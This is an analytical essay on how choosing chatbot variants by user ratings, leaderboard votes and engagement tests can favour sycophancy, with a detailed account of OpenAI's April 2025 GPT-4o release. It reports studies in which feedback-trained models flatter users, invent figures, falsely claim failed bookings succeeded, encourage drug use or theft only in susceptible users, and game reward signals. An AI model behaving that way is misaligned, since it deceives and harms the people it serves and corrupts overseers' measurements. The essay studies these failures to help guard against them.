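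Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra flattery can backfire. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing with a stranger. Most decisions affected participants' pay. Before some decisions they talked with a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary consumer products, and before others with a more sycophantic version. In the ordinary version, 62 percent of the arguments supported the choice the participant was already leaning toward, compared with 77 percent in the more sycophantic version.

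Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less likely to ask for it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. Their choice had a small chance of determining which chatbot they got later, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

In this case, the higher-rated chatbot also gave better advice. The ordinary chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations overall, which most of the 249 researchers who made forecasts had not expected. It also made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on their leanings and seemed to help less with accuracy, though it made people more certain of their choices.

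Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, selection would work differently from the examples in which more appeal always wins more votes. Selection among finalists scattered evenly around the preferred level would not increase sycophancy on average, because models above and below that level would both lose votes. Biologists call this stabilizing selection. But if a developer tried to make all its finalists more candid, users would tend to choose the least candid of them, which would slow the improvement.

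The level of sycophancy people prefer could also depend on how skillfully a model flatters. These experiments increased sycophancy through instructions in the system prompt, which may have produced clumsy praise. A model that had learned what people respond to might be able to flatter them more before they objected.

### Disagreement or bad manners

People may have disliked the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini for its tone rather than its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain told it to be respectful, but their instructions changed both, and they say they can't separate the effects.

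In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from endorsement, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant overall effect on perceived quality or willingness to return, whereas endorsement raised both. This suggests that agreement itself matters, at least when the question is who was to blame. Tactful disagreement could still be more popular than blunt disagreement.

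If people mainly object to bluntness, a developer can include a tactful, honest variant among the finalists and expect it to do well. If they object to disagreement, that variant will keep losing until the developer makes honesty a separate criterion in the selection.

### When people notice the flattery

People can recognize obvious sycophancy when researchers ask about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how much a chatbot seems to agree uncritically, fawn and show excitement. In one test, participants rated the highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on this scale than the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

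Noticing sycophancy doesn't always reduce trust. Depending on the measure, the correlation between perceived sycophancy and trust ranged from −0.34 to 0.25, probably because people distrust fawning but like enthusiasm. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust.

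Selection by ratings could therefore remove the crudest flattery and leave the kind that people don't recognize. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, participants thought the chatbots that validated them were unbiased. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic model objective or fair when it was only repeating their own view.

Suspicion also doesn't necessarily protect people. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but its advice influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same result for explicit warnings. If labels lower a sycophantic variant's rating, they could help a developer avoid choosing it, even though they don't protect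 its users from its influence.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants made decisions involving real money and preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. People probably care more about accuracy when more is at stake, which could explain this preference, but the experiment also differed from the others in many ways besides payment. The sums were mostly a few dollars, so the result doesn't show what people would want when choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment.

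### How far ratings and considered judgments differ

In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. Users' ratings after a conversation don't always reflect this. The share of answers that stayed correct under pressure was 22 percentage points higher for the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini than for the default, but the objective version scored about 0.6 points lower on satisfaction. These two differences were measured on different tasks, so they don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

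The difference in satisfaction also didn't correspond to a difference in results when people used the same versions for writing. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two complaint emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise their drafts. Another model graded the emails from 0 to 5. Emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and final emails scored 0.03 points higher with the objective version than with the default (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Candid feedback is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit on this task, though a complaint about headphones may leave little room for one.

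In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks and found that the appeal of sycophancy did not wear off in that time. Those who got a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. Compared with participants who had the neutral version, those with the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. Their sense of being understood by the chatbot also grew over the three weeks.

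Over the same three weeks, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. People in both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, but a developer who looked only at conversation ratings would have missed the difference. Participants were paid to return, so the experiment can't show whether sycophancy makes users come back to a product more often.

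None of these comparisons measures regret directly. To do that, researchers would have to ask people to rate advice when they received it and again once they knew how it had turned out. The difference between the two ratings would show how much of their initial approval of a variant users later withdrew.

### From experiments to selection among variants

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how many votes sycophancy could win. When people chose among three chatbots, 273 picked the sycophantic version and 125 picked its closest rival. If the proportions stayed the same in a choice between only those two, 69 percent would pick the sycophantic version, a lead of about 136 points on Arena's scale.

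Few conversations on a general leaderboard are about personal problems. If one in 20 is, and the two versions are equally popular in the rest, the overall lead is only about 6 points. Finalists from one company also differ much less than versions that researchers have deliberately made different. If the lead in personal conversations were a quarter as large, or 34 points, the overall lead would be less than 2 points. Detecting that lead would take hundreds of thousands of votes, and a small difference in response length would easily outweigh it.

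If half of a product's conversations are personal, the same 34-point lead becomes an overall lead of about 17 points. That exceeds the typical 15-point spread assumed for finalists in the earlier examples and is enough to decide many choices between them.

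## Experiments that optimize models for approval

Choosing among a few finished variants applies only a few bits of selection, so its effects are hard to observe. Researchers have optimized much more strongly for the same kinds of signal, by keeping the best of thousands of answers or by training models on approval. These experiments show in which direction optimizing for approval changes a model, but not how much selection by a leaderboard or an A/B test would change it.

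Their results apply to choosing among finished variants under three conditions. The variants must already differ in the trait, because selection can't create it. The trait must affect the score. The score difference must be large enough to stand out from the noise in the votes.

### Picking the best of many answers

The experiment that most resembles selection comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have been expensive. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models to imitate its choices. They then had a language model write many answers to each prompt, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its gold score.

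As the number of answers grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as d increases. The researchers chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it also fit data on up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

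Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores remained more reliable under selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's scores are evidently imperfect too.

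### Where a choice among 27 falls on the curve

Best-of-27 has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats, so d is about 1.5. For best-of-5 it is 0.9, and for best-of-60,000 it is 3.2. Because the curve is a parabola, the share of the maximum gain that a developer gets depends only on how d compares with its value at the peak:

| Peak at d = | Candidates needed to reach the peak | Share of maximum gain, best of 5 | Share of maximum gain, best of 27 |
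|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 22,000 | 51% | 76% |
| 2 | about 150 | 70% | 94% |
| 1 | about 6 | 99% | 72% |
| 0.7 | about 3 | 92% | −40% |

On this curve, choosing among 27 candidates is worse than picking one at random only if the peak comes before the fourth candidate, which would take a very poor proxy.

The table is only a rough guide, because the candidates in the experiment were single answers from one model. Whole variants may differ in other ways, and nobody has fitted α and β for them.

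The experiment also measures the gap between a judge and a model trained to imitate that judge. No imitation is involved when real people vote on finished variants on Arena, although Arena's AutoEval and Meta's reward models do predict votes. The gap that matters most there is between people's votes and the substance of the answers. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves this gap out, including cases where labelers choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

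### When further selection does harm

Later work found that an imperfect score doesn't have to produce a peak in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that rates every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so more selection never hurts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns: true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

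*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the case in which quality rises and then falls. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. In a small sample the best answer is usually correct. In a very large one, the top scorer is probably a wrong answer with an extreme score. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

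n = exp( (difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in spread)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 point and the spreads by 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the spreads differ by 0.5, it happens at about seven, though the formula is least accurate for such small numbers. Similarly, if flattering model variants did worse on average but a few were extremely popular, a developer with many candidates could be more likely to release a flattering one than a developer with few.

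Several remedies have had limited success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it. Some training methods learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for them. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem in these methods and may have made it worse.

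Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, real Arena prompts and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained the proxy on M comparisons, varying M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, so each further improvement took many times more data. This pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

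They also proved that if true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, selection with a KL divergence of K can raise it by at most σ√(2K) on average. For best-of-27, this limit is 2.16 standard deviations, close to the expected gain of 2.00 from selecting with a perfect score.

### More convincing without being more correct

Unlike selection, training can teach a model new ways of winning approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model that imitates human judgments. One of their reward models was trained on Arena votes.

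In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer. In another, it wrote programs. The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge whether 250 outputs from each model were correct, with three minutes per answer and ten per program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often:

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
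|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Arena votes (stories) | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Model of readers' judgments (stories) | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two easy tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented statistics and quotations that readers found believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests people tried, so they missed its errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

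In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems with the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never received the story. When they reran the original code, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

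They then reran the experiment that used Arena votes, with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the model learned to score higher on the reward model. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often can't check long sources either.

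The rerun greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But together the two studies illustrate what happened in the breeding example, where the finalists left after screening differed little in substance. With the shortened stories, the model had almost no way to become more correct, so the reward could improve little besides its persuasiveness. With the full stories, becoming more correct increased the reward.

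Similarly, if finalists are equally accurate and voters can't check their answers, voters will favor the one that argues most convincingly, even when it is wrong. If two variants' true approval rates differ by 9.4 points and each variant is judged 250 times, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the more convincing variant would win about 98 percent of the time.

### Manipulation of susceptible users

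Paid judges try to find the right answer, but users may reward a chatbot for encouraging a bad decision. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all their scenarios.

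Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they seemed to want that. In another scenario, it tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the simulated therapy users so that only 2 percent would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details about their personality, and it encouraged harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else reasonable advice.

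Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the harmful behavior. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. When a second model removed problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of traveling. Offline evaluations could therefore let such a variant through to an A/B test.

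Suppose one finalist behaves this way and another doesn't, and the susceptible 2 percent give the manipulative one a thumbs-up 50 percentage points more often. Its overall approval rate would be only 1 percentage point higher. If about half of all ratings are positive, detecting that difference reliably would take about 39,000 ratings per variant. A large live test could collect that many, but a private Arena test with 1,000 votes would usually miss the difference.

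The developer would also need such a variant among the finalists. Manipulation that targets a small group is probably rare in models that haven't trained on user feedback, so a choice among five would seldom select it. But checkpoints from a single training run on user feedback can easily differ in whether they manipulate a small group. Williams and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward, as they expected a developer to do. Harmful behavior generally became more extreme as training went on, so choosing by reward tended to favor it.

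The study's use of simulated users is a weakness. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that simulated users are more sycophantic than the models they talk to, while real users are less so. Real users may therefore be harder to win over by agreeing with them. Williams and colleagues argue that their result holds if even a small minority of real users respond like the simulated ones.

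*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) also examines training for satisfaction on a mixed population. It distinguishes between a model becoming readier to take any user's side and a model becoming worse at distinguishing users who are at fault from those who are not. As its title indicates, the concern is the first change. Selection could act more easily on a general readiness to take users' sides than on targeted manipulation, because the general change affects many more conversations and so has a larger effect on the average rating.

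### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts that would beat a competitor's. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of texts. The first training method taught the model to imitate the winning text. The second also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both texts. Another model checked the results for misrepresentation and similar faults.

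The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The model with the 14 percent rise won 55.9 percent of its contests against the untrained model, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. Three checks of the untrained model's pitches gave rates between 1.76 and 2.54 percent, so the increase is hard to distinguish from noise.

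Other increases were clearer. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing invented numbers rose from 1.66 percent before training to 4.79 percent afterwards. Some of these errors were small but serious, such as reporting 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

These results allow a rough test of selection. Suppose a developer had the untrained model and the two trained ones as finalists, and released the one that won its contests against both others:

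| Task and model | Invented numbers, untrained model | Invented numbers, audience's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% |

The model the audience preferred output more made-up numbers than the untrained model in three of the four cases, and fewer in the fourth. Which of the two trained models was chosen made less difference than whether the developer had trained for the audience at all. In the Llama election task, both trained models had the same rate of made-up numbers.

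The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased. But invented numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Real people partly shared the simulated audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama model's description 56.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 43 Arena points. This doesn't show that they preferred misleading descriptions, since nearly all of the model's descriptions passed the misrepresentation check.

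The effect would be much smaller if the finalists were more similar. Suppose five variants' rates of misrepresentation have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about the size of the increase in Llama's pitches, and a correlation of 0.5 with their true sales scores. Choosing the variant with the highest true score would raise misrepresentation by about 0.17 points on average. If the choice relied on measured scores, and the standard deviation of the measurement error were twice that of the true scores, the rise would be about 0.08 points.

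Variants with the same training can differ in honesty because of their instructions. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested AI merchants in a simulated marketplace and changed only the wording of their instructions. Under pressure to win sales, the merchants invented product details in 82 to 99 percent of cases without an instruction to be honest, and in 43 to 93 percent with one. Only a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation helped much, and it worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two open models. Choosing among system prompts by sales could therefore select for lying if buyers can't check the claims, though a longer test could favor honesty if buyers discover the lies and stop buying.

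Dishonesty may also be hard to detect from a model's tone. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents used bland language while making offers that would leave the other side worse off than if it had walked away. A developer who screened finalists only for pushy or deceptive wording could miss such offers.

### A live comparison of trained variants

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closest to showing what happens when developers train for approval and then choose among the results. The researchers built a reward model to predict whether users would give a reply a "love" reaction. They trained one variant with a moderate weight on this prediction and another with a high weight, then tested both against a baseline on live users.

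The moderate variant received 9.7 percent more love reactions than the baseline, and the high-weight variant received 28 percent more. The increases were greatest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. But when the researchers read the high-weight variant's replies, they could also see reward hacking, meaning behavior that raises the score without serving the score's purpose.

All three conditions for selection are plausible here. Training made the variants different, the difference changed how users reacted, and a live product can collect enough reactions to measure that change. A developer who looked only at love reactions would have released the high-weight variant. A developer who also rejected variants with visible reward hacking would have released the moderate one and kept about a third of the increase.

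## Live A/B tests and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the love-reaction experiment, researchers could see that the most popular variant was gaming its score. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company released the variant users liked best, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

### How OpenAI chose HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. Tests of intelligence and safety narrowed these to a handful, which OpenAI then tried on live users. Users preferred the answers of one version,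 known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and excessive in its praise. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers worried about the tone and some felt that the behavior was slightly off. According to both accounts, OpenAI released HH because the people in the A/B test liked it.

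OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore GG, the version from late March.

People in the test liked a model that the public mocked, possibly because an A/B test averages everyone's reactions, while public complaints come from the people who object most. If one user in 1,000 had objected strongly enough to complain, that would have been half a million people. In the test, the same share of users would have changed the average approval rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. After the release, users could also compare screenshots and see that the model called other people geniuses too, which would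 make the praise mean less. These explanations are guesses, since OpenAI's account gives no figures for the test.

### What training did and what the test did

The sycophancy itself came from training. OpenAI believes the user ratings it had added to the rewards, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

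OpenAI then used the A/B test to pick HH from the finalists. Neither account gives the number of finalists, but if "a handful" means four to eight, the test applied at most two to three bits of selection. Counting GG, which OpenAI could have kept, as another option raises this limit only slightly.

Training could use far more information about what users liked. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which the blogger Jonathan Low reposted at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). Employees called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Each choice carries at most one bit, so a day could supply more than a million bits,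 although many of the choices would have provided the same information.

The effect of the A/B test depends on how sycophantic the losing finalists were. If all of them flattered as much as HH, the test made no difference. If HH was the only strongly sycophantic one of the five, a random choice would have released it 20 percent of the time, whereas the test made its release almost certain. The published accounts don't identify which finalists were trained on the ratings. But users preferred HH to the others, so the finalists probably differed somewhat in whatever users were responding to.

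OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be right, but users were also more likely to return to HH daily, so a developer who replaced thumbs-up ratings with next-day return rates would still have chosen it.

### Why going back to GG didn't remove the flattery

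After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Choosing a finished model means accepting all of its behavior, so OpenAI couldn't combine GG's coding ability with an older version's tone without more training.

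HH could share a fault with GG without inheriting its weights, because the two versions could share a training method. Schechner and colleagues trace this method back to the original GPT-4o of May 2024. Prerelease versions trained heavily on user preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on Arena, it did far better than expected. This result led engineers to keep using user preference signals in later updates, although some employees warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

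People's votes had therefore helped to select a training method as well as a model. Each new version trained with it could become sycophantic again, even if it started from fresh weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so there were several chances for this to happen.

Going back one version undoes only the latest round of selection. In the earlier example of five rounds, returning to the fourth winner would remove a fifth of the total gain.

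HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain most of the harm that people have linked to ChatGPT's flattery. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. People disagree about how far ChatGPT caused these crises. OpenAI and others say it's unclear whether those affected would have become ill anyway.

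### Objections and new tests

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could criticize a model before launch. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and some experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't already have one.

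A blocking test is stronger than another score in an average, because a model can't make up for failing it by being popular. If two of five finalists fail, only the other three can win the A/B test. But users may still prefer the most flattering of those three, so a lenient threshold would remove only the worst cases.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. An A/B test can evidently measure sycophancy if the company examines the replies as well as users' reactions to them. But many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

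### The return to growth targets

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's release, says the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return rate has a clear advantage over time spent, because a chatbot that answers a question in one minute instead of ten loses nine minutes of use but may gain a regular user. But people also return to a chatbot because it flatters them or they have become attached to it, and return rate alone can't distinguish these reasons from usefulness.

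In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told employees OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That growth could come from new users or from existing users opening ChatGPT slightly more often, for example one extra day about every seven weeks for someone who opens it three days a week.

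Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman went further on December 1 and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, even if this delayed other projects. Schechner and colleagues add that he asked in the memo for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of Arena as an example of the intended result. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want this, because an earlier shift toward such signals had raised daily use so much that one person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump".

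Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals. The company said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety testing. The memo shows that the incentive to please users remained after the GPT-4o affair, but not that later models flattered people more.

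### Other companies' results

xAI's Grok 4.1 was more popular than Grok 4 but also more sycophantic. It won 64.78 percent of comparisons with its predecessor on live traffic, which corresponds to a lead of about 106 Arena points. Its two modes took the top two places on Arena's text leaderboard, where Grok 4 was 33rd. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy test that asks factual questions while suggesting a wrong answer, to see whether the model agrees. The sycophancy rate was 19 percent for the mode that reasons before answering and 23 percent for the one that doesn't, compared with 7 percent for Grok 4.

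A live comparison of a new model with an old one applies at most one bit of selection, so training must have produced most of this change. xAI had used reinforcement learning to improve Grok's style and personality, among other things. It had also trained the model to be less sycophantic, which helped, but evidently not enough to bring sycophancy back down to Grok 4's level. The results show that a model can win easily with users while getting worse on a standard sycophancy test. They can't show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them, since so much changed between the two models.

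Anthropic reported a change in the opposite direction. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a brief review of company announcements. The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show whose models were more sycophantic. But competition for users doesn't push every new model toward more flattery.

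Meta's social chatbots changed in ways that are harder to judge. Across the 15 versions that Nie and colleagues describe, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and the chatbots lectured users less often. Unnecessary refusals on user traffic fell from more than 20 percent to less than 5 percent, which is an improvement. Among the new features, letting characters generate pictures on request raised engagement breadth by 1.7 percent.

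The same models got worse at some tasks that matter less to a social app. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5 percent on a difficult mathematics benchmark, compared with 68 percent for the Llama model Meta built it on. Meta noticed the decline because it ran separate benchmarks. An engagement test would probably have missed it, because few people ask an Instagram character to solve equations.

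*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* shows that a small amount of user feedback can decide a live test. Users gave a love reaction to only about one reply in 1,000, so the most popular variant's 28 percent lead amounted to about 280 extra reactions per million prompts. The lead was statistically clear, but that variant's helpfulness score, assigned by a model trained for the task, fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the moderate variant.

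People often gave love reactions at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of the most popular variant's replies, compared with 0.7 percent of the baseline's, sometimes when the user hadn't tried to leave. The researchers suspected that such behavior could eventually reduce engagement.

They also suggested predicting love reactions before any live test. Across ten earlier models, their reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that A/B tests later measured. A developer could use such predictions to stop unpopular variants from reaching users. The researchers recommended combining the predictions with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the reward model mainly captured a positive tone.

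### Chai's field experiments

The clearest published evidence about conversation length and return rate comes from Chai, an app where millions of people chat with AI characters for entertainment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with an open 6-billion-parameter model that Chai had trained further on novels. The chatbot generated four replies for each turn, and a small reward model selected one to send.

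The researchers compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, and the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another. The third predicted whether both would happen. They assigned a separate group of new users to each version and to a baseline without a reward model, then followed them for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in the share of users active on day 30 |
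|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer who chose by conversation length would have picked the version with the smallest gain in user retention, less than half the gain of the best version. Length was still somewhat useful as a guide, since all three versions beat the baseline on both measures.

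The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. If these are standard errors, the difference between the first two versions is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference between the second and third is small enough to be due to chance.

Chai's usual procedure could have missed this result, because a short screening test can discard the version that would have done best in a longer one. Chai normally began with a test of about 12 hours and ran a 30-day test only if a system beat the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, once the first version had set the record, the second would not have reached the 30-day test.

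The benefit also grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. If it was zero on the first day, a one-week test would show only about 57 percent of the effect on day 30.

Delays also shortened conversations, by 3 percent for one added second and 6 percent for two. A variant that takes longer to work out a better answer is therefore at a disadvantage, at least on an entertainment app.

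In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran another 30-day test on Chai, this time comparing whole models. They assigned thousands of users to each of three small models, to OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and to a mixture that picked one of the small models at random for every reply. GPT-3.5 had higher engagement than any of the small models alone, but the mixture beat it on both engagement and retention, apparently because users enjoyed the variety.

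One of the small models, Vicuna, began with lower retention than the mixture but lost users more slowly. Lu and colleagues note that it could catch up given enough time. The winner then depends on when the developer ends the test.

None of the Chai experiments measured whether the conversations were good for people. Better retention may be a reasonable goal for an entertainment app, but it is weaker evidence of quality when people ask for advice.

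### What a short test misses

A week-long test measures how people use a product while it is still new to them. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, people in every group sent fewer messages and used the chatbot on fewer days as time went on. A variant that is more exciting at first could win a one-week test and lose its advantage by the second month. Companies also have little time for longer tests. OpenAI's five major updates in a year came about ten weeks apart on average, so a 30-day test would take nearly half the time between updates.

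Long conversations can be a poor sign even for a company that cares only about usage. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied Zo, an earlier Microsoft social chatbot, and found that people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results from Chai.

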